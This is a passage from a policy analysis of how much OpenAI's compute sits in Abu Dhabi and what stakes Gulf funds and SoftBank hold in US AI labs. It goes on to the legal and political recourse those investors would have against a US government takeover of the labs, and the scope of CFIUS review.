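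The US also has a much weaker form of reach through American technology. US companies had some role, including supplying hardware, in 93% of the AI projects by value. American companies designed the GPUs in every AI project whose GPUs the researchers could identify. US export controls can therefore affect nearly all advanced data centers outside China, mostly by blocking future shipments.

### How much of OpenAI's compute could be in Abu Dhabi?

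The national averages may not describe any particular lab. OpenAI's largest known foreign site is Stargate UAE, and the site's share of OpenAI's total capacity depends on how much the rest of that capacity grows before the full 1 GW opens.

Epoch AI's median estimate for completion of the full gigawatt is January 2028, which assumes that builders start the remaining eight buildings over several months. If they had started all eight at once in December 2025, it could have been ready by the third quarter of 2027. When G42 reported on progress in October 2025, it gave no date for anything beyond the first 200 MW, according to Varghese in *New update on Stargate UAE*.

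OpenAI's total is harder to project. Epoch AI cites the company's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a plan for 30 GW by 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *目標相當宏大 OpenAI擬在2030年算力增至30GW* (2026). The Taiwanese news site doubted that chipmakers could supply enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to feed data to their processors.

In the high case, Abu Dhabi reaches 1 GW on schedule in January 2028, and OpenAI has only 10 GW in total, the least that "double-digit" can mean. The site is then 10% of OpenAI's capacity by electrical power. It is about 12% by computing power, because its chips would be newer than OpenAI's average. The 12% figure assumes that all the capacity OpenAI adds in 2026 and 2027 has the computing power per megawatt that Epoch expects for the site's two stages.

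In the **low case**, only the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi is running at the end of 2028, and OpenAI is on course for 30 GW by the start of 2030. If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027 and grows at a constant percentage rate, it will have about 19 GW at the end of 2028, and Abu Dhabi will be about 1% of the total.

If OpenAI and the builders both keep to their schedules, the site's share would fall from about 8% at completion to 5% a year later, because the site would stay at 1 GW while OpenAI kept growing. Later phases of the campus, if built, could raise the share again.

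The high case could be too low if OpenAI falls badly behind. Abu Dhabi would hold a fifth of OpenAI's capacity if the whole gigawatt were open while OpenAI had just 5 GW in total, which outside forecasters expect it to reach by the end of 2026. OpenAI's gigawatt figures may also include cooling and other overheads, though Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that its past figures count only the power for computers, as the 1 GW in Abu Dhabi does. If OpenAI's forecasts include overheads of 30%, its computers will use less power than the announced totals suggest, and the 10% in the high case would become 13%.

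OpenAI's recent contracts make a large foreign share less likely. The company claims to have reached its target of 10 GW in the United States years before the original 2029 date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. It had signed contracts for 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, so much of the 10 GW could not yet have been running. OpenAI also paused its British project because of energy costs and dropped its site in Norway, though it also turned down an expansion of its Texas campus. The SB Energy lease alone is for ten times the planned capacity of Stargate UAE.

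These percentages cover only one site, so OpenAI's total foreign share could be higher. But doubling the figure in the high case would take another 1 GW of unknown foreign capacity.

### What data would settle the question?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, so a breakdown of their AI chips by country would answer most of this question. The companies have this information, but outsiders who estimate chip ownership do not. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* treats location as outside its scope and notes that American cloud companies often build abroad.

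American accounting rules require listed companies to report how much of their property is in the United States and how much is abroad, unless this is impracticable. But the totals combine chips with offices, warehouses and cables. The book value of equipment also falls each year, so a new GPU counts for more than an old one of the same power. A separate figure for servers in each country would be much more useful.

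Solving the operator problem would require finding out which company holds the administrator credentials at each large foreign site, rather than just whose name is on the building. Richardson and colleagues released their dataset, so other researchers could start with the largest projects that have no known operator and add projects announced since 2024. Because a few projects account for so much of the value, checking the 50 largest would probably improve the estimate more than adding hundreds of small ones.

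For the labs, the missing documents are their cloud contracts, which would show how many megawatts they rent in each country, until when, and whether they may transfer the capacity. The US government could ask for these contracts without a national project. BIS has some of this information in its licence files, but only for countries where it requires a licence, so a data center in Norway or Japan would usually not appear there.

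## What do Gulf funds and SoftBank own in American AI labs, and what could they do to stop a takeover?

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, owns about 13% of OpenAI. Gulf funds own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their exact stakes are seldom public, but most are probably a few percent or less. As far as outsiders can tell, none of these investors has enough votes to stop the US government from buying a lab or taking it over. They could demand a fair price, though, and the Gulf governments could retaliate.

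### Who owns what

SoftBank bought its stake in OpenAI in stages. It committed up to $40 billion in 2025 and planned to pass $10 billion of that to other investors, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) puts SoftBank's stake at about 11% by the end of that year. SoftBank then agreed to invest another $30 billion in three instalments, on terms set out in SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The last instalment, in October 2026, brought its total investment to $64.6 billion, as Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) reported.

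OpenAI has since raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Even if SoftBank bought none of the new shares, its stake would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

OpenAI has not published a full list of its shareholders. It has confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. OpenAI had not decided when to list, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. It has to publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors, so the names of its largest holders may come out in 2027, when CNBC's sources expect the listing.

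Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. US rules require a company to name anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. EnterpriseAM found no Gulf investor at 5% in the filing, which mentions the Gulf only in its notes on where the shares can be marketed. The only large holders the filing discloses are Amazon, with about 14.7% after the listing, and Google's parent, Alphabet, with about 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

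The table shows the main foreign stakes as of late November 2026.

| Investor | Lab | Share | What is known | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | About 13% | $64.6 billion invested | Oct 2026 |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Has invested | Oct 2026 |
| MGX | Anthropic | Not disclosed; under 5% | Co-led a $30 billion funding round in February | Oct 2026 |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | Not disclosed; under 5% | Has invested | Oct 2026 |
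| Vehicles linked to Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Not disclosed; under 5% | One bought about $500 million of shares in 2024 | Oct 2026 |
| Vehicles linked to IHC (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Not disclosed; under 5% | Have invested | Oct 2026 |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Not disclosed; under 5% | More than $4.5 billion invested | Nov 2026 |
| MGX and QIA | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Not disclosed | Joined a $6 billion round | Dec 2024 |
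| Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Not disclosed | Joined the same $6 billion round | Dec 2024 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Not disclosed | Announced a $3 billion investment | Feb 2026 |

An investor could own tens of billions of dollars of Anthropic stock without reaching 5%. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so 5% would be $55 billion. The Gulf stakes are probably much smaller. The investors in February's round, which valued Anthropic at $380 billion, together bought about 8% of the company. MGX was one of several leading investors in the round, so it probably bought no more than 1% or 2%, not counting any shares it acquired in other rounds.

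Investors in xAI saw their percentage stakes shrink when SpaceX acquired the company in February 2026. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so an investor with 1% of xAI ended up with about 0.2% of the combined company.

The Abu Dhabi investors have close ties and would probably act together in a dispute with Washington. Mubadala and G42 jointly founded MGX, and Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, chairs both MGX and IHC, a large conglomerate.

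Some of the foreign money comes from companies outside the Gulf. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was one of the companies that bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing.

### Foreign money in American data centers

In January 2025, OpenAI named SoftBank, Oracle, MGX and itself as the first equity investors in Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Press reports at the time gave SoftBank and OpenAI about 40% each, but the venture does not appear to have published its ownership. Other companies own or run much of the capacity now called Stargate, such as the Abilene site that Oracle provides to OpenAI.

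SoftBank also builds power plants and data centers itself, mainly through its American energy company, SB Energy. Another SoftBank subsidiary paid $9.5 billion in advance for power equipment. SoftBank changed its plans and lost $2.9 billion of that payment, Observer reports. The equipment was for American data center projects, including one in Pike County, Ohio, according to Minfin's *SoftBank втратив $7 млрд* (2026). In September, SoftBank completed its $3.1 billion purchase of DigitalBridge, an asset manager whose funds own part of Vantage, the developer of a Stargate campus in Wisconsin.

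Gulf funds have bought into data center companies too. In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock, Nvidia and several partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. The same month, Mubadala invested in Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus. G42's cloud company Core42, which is expanding in New York and Minneapolis, secured $550 million from the British bank HSBC in June 2026.

All of these buildings are on US soil, so a foreign landlord could sue over the rent but couldn't keep federal officers out. Core42 differs slightly because it operates its sites, so the government would need Core42's engineers to hand over the machines. If they refused, a federal judge could hold the American subsidiary in contempt or appoint someone else to run it.

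Foreign investors have more influence over data centers that are still under construction. A half-built campus needs money every month, and a backer that stops paying can delay it by a year without breaking any American order. SoftBank has already dropped some equipment purchases, apparently for commercial reasons.

### Votes and board seats

Anthropic's share structure gives outside investors very little say. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

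- Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote per share.
- Class N, which mainly belongs to business partners such as Amazon, has no votes except where the law requires them.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to the seven founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and elects a majority of the board.
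- Class E, for other employees, has votes only on a few matters.

The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, which leaves 49.9% for everyone else. An investor with just under 5% of Class A, the most it can hold without Anthropic having to name it, would have less than 2.5% of the votes. A Gulf fund could buy shares from Amazon, and those shares would generally convert to Class A and gain votes in the sale. But Amazon and Google together own only 28% of the company, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, and even a buyer of their entire combined stake could not outvote the founders.

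A merger would normally need approval from both the board and the voting shareholders. The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so the Trust's directors or the founders could probably block a voluntary sale to the government. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The decision does not depend on foreign investors in either case.

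If the company that holds the founders' share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without paying for it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Class A votes would then count for about twice as much, but the Trust would still choose most of the board.

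The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can remove them. When the company reorganized in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and employees the rest. SoftBank's announcement of its 2026 investment gives the price, payment dates and type of share, but does not mention a board seat or a veto. SoftBank would probably have disclosed a veto over a merger, because its own shareholders would want to know, but the full contract isn't public.

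SoftBank might be able to block a merger because it bought preferred shares. Holders of these shares are usually paid before common shareholders if the company fails, and in a private company they often have to approve a merger in a separate vote. Whether SoftBank alone could refuse would depend on how OpenAI groups its preferred shares for that vote and how many of them SoftBank has. SoftBank's new shares convert automatically to common shares when OpenAI lists, which normally ends rights of this kind, so a listing in 2027 may remove any veto SoftBank has.

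Foreign investors in xAI now own shares in SpaceX because the two companies merged. Before the merger, SpaceX reported to the Federal Communications Commission that Elon Musk held well over half of its votes. A few small Gulf shareholders could not have overruled him then and probably cannot now.

Large investors also receive financial reports and sometimes technical briefings. This information could be valuable to a foreign government even if the investor has no vote, and CFIUS can restrict access to it.

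Investors have the most influence over a lab when it needs their next payment. Under its March 2025 agreement with OpenAI, SoftBank could cut its $40 billion commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganize by the end of the year. OpenAI met the deadline, and SoftBank has since paid everything it promised in that agreement and the next one. Minfin reported that SoftBank was likely to join OpenAI's November round, which would have given it another chance to set conditions.

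In a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favored taking money from Gulf investors on purely financial terms but warned that the prospect of further investment could give them soft power over the company. They have less of that power now that Anthropic has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. OpenAI, which had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, depends more on new money.

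### A right to block and a right to be paid

A shareholder can have a strong claim to compensation without any power to stop a takeover. Whether it has the claim, the power or both depends on how the government consolidates the labs.

| How the government gains control | Who decides | What a foreign shareholder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the lab in a merger | The board and the voting shareholders | Vote its shares; ask a court to set a fair price |
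| Takes the shares or assets under a new law | Congress and the President | Sue for compensation |
| Orders the operator to supply compute | The President | Very little as a shareholder |
| Signs a contract with the lab | The lab's managers and board | Use any consent rights it has; sue the directors |
| Accepts newly issued shares | The board, sometimes with a shareholder vote | Vote if there is one; otherwise accept a smaller percentage |

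Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, shareholders who oppose a cash merger can ask the Court of Chancery to determine the fair value of their shares. This process, called appraisal, normally takes place after the merger has gone through. A fund that wins gets more money but doesn't reverse the merger.

The government could avoid most of this by using an order or a contract, which would leave the foreign shareholders where they are.

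If the government did take the shares, the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", even for foreign owners. In 1917 the US government requisitioned two ships that an American yard was building for a Russian company, the Russian Volunteer Fleet. The Supreme Court held in 1931 that the company was entitled to compensation on the same terms as an American owner, even though the United States did not recognize the Soviet government.

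Courts will not normally stop a lawful taking if the owner can sue for payment afterwards, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Knick v. Township of Scott* in 2019. Any owner, foreign or American, can ask for an injunction on the ground that the President had no authority to act, as the steel companies did in 1952. That argument would fail if Congress had authorized the taking by law.

Foreign owners face two extra obstacles to compensation. The Court of Federal Claims hears most large compensation claims against the US government, and foreigners can sue there only if their own country lets Americans sue its government. A Gulf fund might have to prove that its country does, unless it held its shares through an American company. The Fifth Amendment also may not protect a foreign state's own property. Some American courts have held that a foreign state is not a "person" with a right to due process,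 though they have been more willing to grant that right to state companies that run their own affairs. SoftBank is not state-owned, so it has a stronger claim than MGX or QIA.

A sovereign wealth fund might try to claim immunity as part of a foreign state. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 limits what American courts can seize from a foreign government, for example to pay a judgment. Congress can still authorize a seizure, as it did in 2024 when it gave the President the power to confiscate Russian state assets.

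The price of SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI could vary by about $50 billion depending on which valuation date the court used. The stake was worth about $111 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, and about $163 billion at November's valuation. The government would also argue that part of the value came from the expectation of public money, while SoftBank would argue that both valuations were too low for a company on the verge of superintelligence.

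SoftBank has particular reasons to care about the price. It has a $10 billion loan tied to the value of its OpenAI shares, and a large fall in that value can force it to repay early or put up more collateral. The OpenAI shares are not pledged as collateral, so no lender could seize them or demand a say in a sale. SoftBank also lost $7 billion in the quarter to September, and its own shares have fallen by more than half since June. It might therefore welcome a prompt cash offer near the latest valuation.

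### What treaties add

A 1953 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation between the United States and Japan gives SoftBank some extra protection. Each country may take property from the other's companies only for a public purpose and with prompt, just compensation. The compensation must equal the property's full value, and the government must arrange it by the time it takes the property. The treaty also requires a government that nationalizes a company with substantial Japanese ownership to treat it no worse than other companies.

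OpenAI couldn't use the treaty because it is an American company. Neither could SoftBank's American subsidiaries, since the Supreme Court held in 1982 that a New York subsidiary of Sumitomo, a Japanese trading company, did not count as Japanese. But a protocol to the treaty extends the right to compensation to property that Japanese companies own indirectly, so SoftBank would have a claim whether the government took its OpenAI shares or OpenAI's assets.

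SoftBank cannot bring that claim to an international tribunal itself. Japan would have to take it up with the United States and, if diplomacy failed, go to the International Court of Justice in The Hague. The US government could respond that the treaty allows measures necessary to protect a country's "essential security interests", but that defense might fail. In 2023 the Court rejected a similar American argument about the assets of Iranian companies and held that the United States owed compensation under a 1955 treaty with Iran. Iran had brought that case almost seven years earlier, which suggests the Court would be little use to an investor trying to stop a national project in time.

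Congress could also override the treaty inside the United States. When a statute and an older treaty conflict, American courts apply the statute. Japan could still hold the United States responsible under international law, but no American judge would order the shares returned on that basis.

The United States has no investment treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, although it has one with Bahrain and a trade agreement with Oman that covers investment. A short 1933 agreement with Saudi Arabia guarantees Saudi citizens and their property treatment in line with general international law, but it provides no tribunal where investors could bring claims. American companies have no treaty right to arbitration against those three governments either, for example if the UAE seized Microsoft's servers.

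Singapore's GIC is much better placed than any of the Gulf funds to challenge a takeover, because the US–Singapore free trade agreement, in force since 2004, lets investors bring expropriation claims before international arbitrators. The arbitrators may order the government to return the property, but they must let it pay damages instead, so the US government could still keep Anthropic. The agreement also has a security exception.

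A Gulf fund probably could not gain the agreement's protection by moving its shares to a subsidiary in Singapore, because the US government can refuse that protection to foreign-owned companies with no substantial business there.

### What customary international law adds

Countries are also bound by customary international law, the practices that states follow because they regard them as legally required. Under it, a government may take foreigners' property for a public purpose if it does not discriminate and pays compensation. The United States has long argued for a strict version of this rule. In 1938 Secretary of State Cordell Hull insisted that Mexico owed "prompt, adequate and effective" payment for farmland it had taken from Americans. Given that position, the United States would find it awkward to offer Abu Dhabi weaker terms for its stakes in AI labs.

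Customary law protects shareholders less than the Japanese treaty does. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, Belgium claimed compensation for Belgian shareholders of a Canadian company after Spanish decisions ruined the company's business in Spain. The International Court of Justice ruled that only Canada could bring a claim for harm to the company. The UAE could bring a claim on MGX's behalf if the US government took MGX's shares in Anthropic, but not if it took Anthropic's computers and left the shares alone, because only the United States could claim for harm to Anthropic.

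Even with a good claim, the UAE would have nowhere to take it unless the US government agreed. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting the Contra rebels.

A national project would do best to treat all shareholders alike. A law that took only the Gulf funds' shares would look discriminatory. If the government instead bought out every investor at the same price, investors would mainly dispute the amount.

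The closest precedent is probably a dispute with Norway. In August 1917, four months after entering the First World War, the US government requisitioned ships that American yards were building for Norwegian customers. Norway was neutral and friendly, and its shipowners had already made large payments. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and in October 1922 a tribunal in The Hague awarded Norway about $12 million. The United States paid the following year, under protest. Norway was compensated only after the United States had used the shipyards for the war.

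### How investors' governments could retaliate

Because the legal remedies are slow and mostly yield compensation, foreign governments could do more through political pressure. Gulf states have punished Western countries over much smaller matters than the takeover of an AI lab. In 2010, after Canada refused to give Emirati airlines more landing rights, the UAE ended the Canadian military's use of Camp Mirage, a base near Dubai that supplied Canadian forces in Afghanistan. In 2018, after Canada criticized the arrest of women's rights activists in Saudi Arabia, the kingdom expelled the Canadian ambassador and froze new trade and investment, though it continued to sell Canada oil.

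They have been more careful with the United States. In 2016 Saudi officials warned that the kingdom might sell up to $750 billion of American assets if Congress let relatives of September 11 victims sue Saudi Arabia, according to The New York Times. Congress passed the law over President Obama's veto, and no sale close to that size followed. A quick sale would have lowered the price of the kingdom's own assets.

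A Gulf fund that wanted to sell its Anthropic shares in protest might also have to wait. The Tech Portal reports that, with some exceptions, most existing shareholders have agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and those with more than 0.5% for up to a year.

The UAE could withhold some of the $1.4 trillion it has pledged to invest in America over ten years. The full pledge averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's economic output, so much of the money may never arrive whether or not Washington takes over the labs. It would matter more if the UAE stopped paying for projects already under way, such as data centers that MGX had agreed to fund.

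Japan has pledged $550 billion, and the first projects announced under the pledge include a $33 billion gas power plant in Ohio that SB Energy would run. But Japan is less likely to retaliate than the Gulf states, partly because SoftBank is a private company and partly because Japan relies on American protection against China and North Korea. During trade talks in May 2025, Japan's finance minister called the country's holdings of US government debt a possible "card" to play, but two days later he said Japan was not considering selling them.

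The UAE could also close Stargate UAE or seize American companies' equipment there. OpenAI would lose at most 1 GW of capacity from a closure. Microsoft, which has its own cloud data centers in the Emirates, would have more to lose from a wider campaign against American companies. The Emirati government could also disrupt operations without confiscating anything, for example by delaying customs clearance for spare parts or failing a building on a fire inspection.

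American bases matter more. The United States uses Al Dhafra in the UAE and Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest US base in the Middle East. Losing either would disrupt American operations for months, but the US military can move. In 2003 it left Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, where it had faced restrictions on its operations, and moved its command center to Qatar. It later returned to Prince Sultan.

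Oil probably gives the Gulf states less leverage over the United States than its reputation suggests. That reputation comes mostly from the 1973 embargo, when Arab producers cut output over American support for Israel and the price roughly quadrupled. The United States now exports more petroleum than it imports, and most Gulf oil goes to Asia. American drivers would still pay more after a cut, since oil prices are set on a world market, but the producers would lose revenue and hurt Japan, India and China over a decision made in Washington.

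### What the Gulf states would risk

Gulf governments need American technology for the AI industry they would be trying to protect. The chips they use are American, and so is much of the software, as EnterpriseAM notes. No competitor yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and buying from AMD or Qualcomm would not help because their chips need the same US export approvals. G42's current approval expires in April 2027. If the UAE closed an American data center that March, it could hardly expect the US to renew the approval.

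They also rely on the United States for defense. After the Iranian attacks of 2026, the UAE needs American interceptors and the radar data used to aim them. In October 2025, President Trump gave Qatar an unusual guarantee, an executive order under which the United States treats an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to US security. A president could revoke that order unilaterally.

But the United States also depends on the Gulf. A president who cut off Nvidia's shipments to punish the UAE would leave Microsoft and Oracle with unfinished data centers. The threat to withdraw military protection is less credible while American troops are stationed at the bases that need defending.

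The Gulf states would therefore probably start with measures they could easily reverse, such as skipping a funding round or delaying permits, and bargain over what they would get for their shares. Money might not be their main demand. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the region is deliberately making itself part of America's computing network to gain more autonomy over time. Abu Dhabi might accept a lower price if the US government guaranteed it chips and access to the national project's models.

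## What can CFIUS review prevent, and what can it not reach?

CFIUS can delay a foreign investor's purchase of a stake in an American company, attach conditions to it, or send it to the President, who can block or reverse it. CFIUS cannot combine AI labs or give orders to the operator of a data center in another country. It probably can't review many of the small foreign stakes in the labs, because those investors get no influence over the company and no access to its technology.

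When CFIUS was created in 1975, it had no power to block investments. Abdelhady's *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment* traces the change to 1987, when the Japanese company Fujitsu dropped its plan to buy the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor after officials and the American chip industry objected. Fairchild already had a foreign owner, the French company Schlumberger. Opponents of the deal complained that the government had no legal means of stopping one like it, and in 1988 Congress provided those means in section 721 of the Defense Production Act. Unlike the Act's priority powers, section 721 is permanent.

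The Treasury Secretary chairs CFIUS, and its members include the Defense, Commerce, Energy, State, Justice and Homeland Security departments. Most of these departments would also take part in a national project, so CFIUS would not be an outside check on it.

### Which investments CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any merger or purchase that could give a foreigner control of a US business. Section 721, in the U.S. Code, defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, even if the investor never uses that power. No fixed percentage counts as control, though Treasury's rules exclude purely passive investors who hold 10% of the votes or less. Under the same rules, some ordinary protections for minority investors, such as a veto over the sale of all the company's assets, do not amount to control. If SoftBank's preferred shares let it block a sale of OpenAI, that right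 alone would not give SoftBank control.

In 2018 Congress extended the law to investments without control, and U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put the change into effect. CFIUS can now review even a tiny stake if the company works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and if the investor gets at least one of the following:

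- access to technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate a director
- a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

Most large labs probably qualify as companies of this kind. Treasury's rules cover, for example, a business that holds identifiable health data on more than a million people, and ChatGPT's users share a great deal of health information with it. Whether a lab's models count as critical technology depends mainly on whether US export controls apply to them.

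A Gulf fund that owns 2% of Anthropic's ordinary shares, with no board seat and no technical briefings, is probably outside CFIUS's authority, even if it receives financial reports about the company, because those don't count as technical information. CFIUS would have authority over a fund that owned only 0.2% but could send an observer to board meetings. The agreements from the labs' private funding rounds are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell which kind of stake each fund has.

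A foreign investor can also stay outside CFIUS review by investing through an American fund. If an American manager runs the fund and the investor can neither direct its decisions nor see technical information, the U.S. Code generally excludes the investment from review, even if the investor sits on the fund's advisory committee.

G42's investment in Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI chips, shows how much CFIUS review depends on the type of share. G42 was already a small shareholder and Cerebras's largest customer when it agreed in 2024 to buy another $335 million of shares. The two companies notified CFIUS of the purchase, then changed it so that G42 would get only non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS no longer needed to review it. Cerebras filed to go public in September 2024, but the unfinished review held up the listing. At the end of March 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had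 cleared the sale. The companies still faced a delay of about six months despite the switch to non-voting shares, perhaps because G42 was also Cerebras's main customer.

### When an investor has to file

Most filings are voluntary. Investors file because clearance protects the deal from later review, and because CFIUS can open a case without a filing. Filing is mandatory in two cases.

A state-backed investor has to file when it buys a "substantial interest" in one of the sensitive companies described above. *Substantial interest*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), defines this as at least 25% of the company's votes, bought by an investor in which a single foreign state holds at least 49%. At Anthropic's offer price, a quarter of the company would cost about $275 billion and would still not bring a quarter of the votes, because the founders hold 50.1% of them. The rule is therefore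 almost irrelevant to the labs, but it could matter for data center companies, where a Gulf fund may well take a quarter of the shares.

The other exception applies to both private and state-backed investors. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires a filing when the US company makes critical technology that it could not export to the investor without a licence, and the investor gets control or one of the three rights listed above. The filing is due 30 days before the deal closes. The rule exempts technology that qualifies for certain export exceptions, one of which covers many exports to countries in group A:5. The UAE joined that group in July 2026, so the change in export rules may also have exempted some Emirati investors from filing.

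CFIUS can waive the filing requirement for state-backed investors that decide independently of their government. It granted no such waivers in 2025, according to its annual report to Congress. That year, its staff found thousands of unfiled deals, looked closely at 90, opened inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

### From filing to decision

An investor can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. CFIUS can then investigate for up to another 45 days, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. If CFIUS sends the case to the President, the President has 15 days to decide. The formal limit for the whole process is 120 days.

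A review can take much longer, because the parties may withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the deadlines. Of the 207 notices in 2025, parties withdrew 61 and refiled 51. They usually refiled to gain time to consider CFIUS's conditions, after it had told them that the deal posed a security risk. Parties abandoned seven deals for security reasons and three for commercial ones. The deadlines also stop when government funding lapses, as it did from 1 October to 12 November 2025.

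Most investors have an easier time. CFIUS cleared 67% of the year's cases in the first stage, not counting days lost to lapses in funding. But Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) notes that the number of abandoned deals rose and that presidents decided four cases across 2024 and 2025, so bad outcomes have become more common even though the number of filings is stable.

SoftBank has been through CFIUS review several times. It agreed to buy most of Sprint, then the third-largest American mobile operator, in October 2012, and CFIUS cleared the $21.6 billion deal with conditions in May 2013. The conditions let the government approve one of Sprint's directors, who would oversee security, and veto some suppliers of network equipment. SoftBank and Sprint also promised to remove Huawei equipment from the network of Clearwire, which Sprint was buying. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to pay $6.5 billion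 for Ampere, an American chip designer, subject to CFIUS approval. It completed the purchase that November, and no conditions are public. Antitrust officials were also examining the deal, so it's unclear how much of the eight months was due to CFIUS.

The official figures don't show whether CFIUS reviewed any Gulf or SoftBank stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. By law CFIUS must keep filings confidential, including the fact that someone has filed. Its public report gives totals by country and industry. In 2025, CFIUS received 23 notices from investors from Japan, 18 from the UAE, four from Saudi Arabia and none from Qatar. The report does not cover 2026, when MGX and SoftBank put more money into the labs. A company can disclose a review itself, as Cerebras did, but silence from the labs would be weak evidence that no review took place.

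### What the fast track changes

CFIUS gives lighter treatment to investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which it lists as "excepted foreign states". If these investors meet further conditions, they are exempt from the filing requirements and CFIUS does not review their non-controlling stakes, but it can still review a purchase that gives them control. To keep this status, a country must screen foreign investment effectively itself, which New Zealand and the United Kingdom had shown by February 2023, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Takes Action Related to Excepted Foreign State* (2023). The main foreign investors in the labs come from Japan, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Singapore, none of which is on the list.

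In his America First Investment Policy of February 2025, President Trump promised a faster route for investors from allied and partner countries. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the policy expressly includes sovereign wealth funds and investments in advanced technology, provided the investors avoid partnerships with America's adversaries. Treasury responded with the Known Investor Program, in which frequent investors give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file. Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) reports that the proposed criteria cover an investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or adversary countries, and don't name eligible countries.

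The program was still a pilot with confidential participants in September 2026. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge, expected it to start fully in early 2027 and said it would not "formally change the timetable", according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). A fund such as MGX might get its answer some weeks sooner because CFIUS would already know who owned it. CFIUS would still have to examine the terms of each deal and would have the same powers to impose conditions.

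### Mitigation agreements

CFIUS can allow a deal under binding conditions, called a mitigation agreement, which it either negotiates or imposes. It applied such measures to about 12% of 2025 notices. At the end of that year, it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its monitors had made 40 site visits during the year.

Many of the conditions in CFIUS's annual report would suit an AI lab, including separate computer networks, limits on who may see certain technology, a ban on moving some equipment or operations abroad, and a government-approved security officer or director. CFIUS can also require its consent before a foreign investor gets a larger stake or more rights.

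CFIUS can impose large fines for breaking an agreement. In 2024 it disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for failing to prevent or promptly report unauthorized access to sensitive data. Since the end of that year, the maximum fine for a new breach has been at least $5 million, or the value of the deal if that is higher.

The conditions most relevant to a national project are assurances that a company will continue to supply the government for a set period. A lab could promise to reserve part of its capacity for the government in return for clearance of a large foreign investment. But the U.S. Code ties the conditions to risks that arise from the investment itself. The risk that a Gulf fund will see a lab's secrets justifies denying the fund access to them, but it seems unlikely to justify making the lab merge with its competitors.

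### If two labs merged

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic merged and gave their shareholders shares in the new company. Neither lab appears to be under foreign control, so the merger would not automatically be a foreign takeover. CFIUS would have to examine what each foreign shareholder received from the merger.

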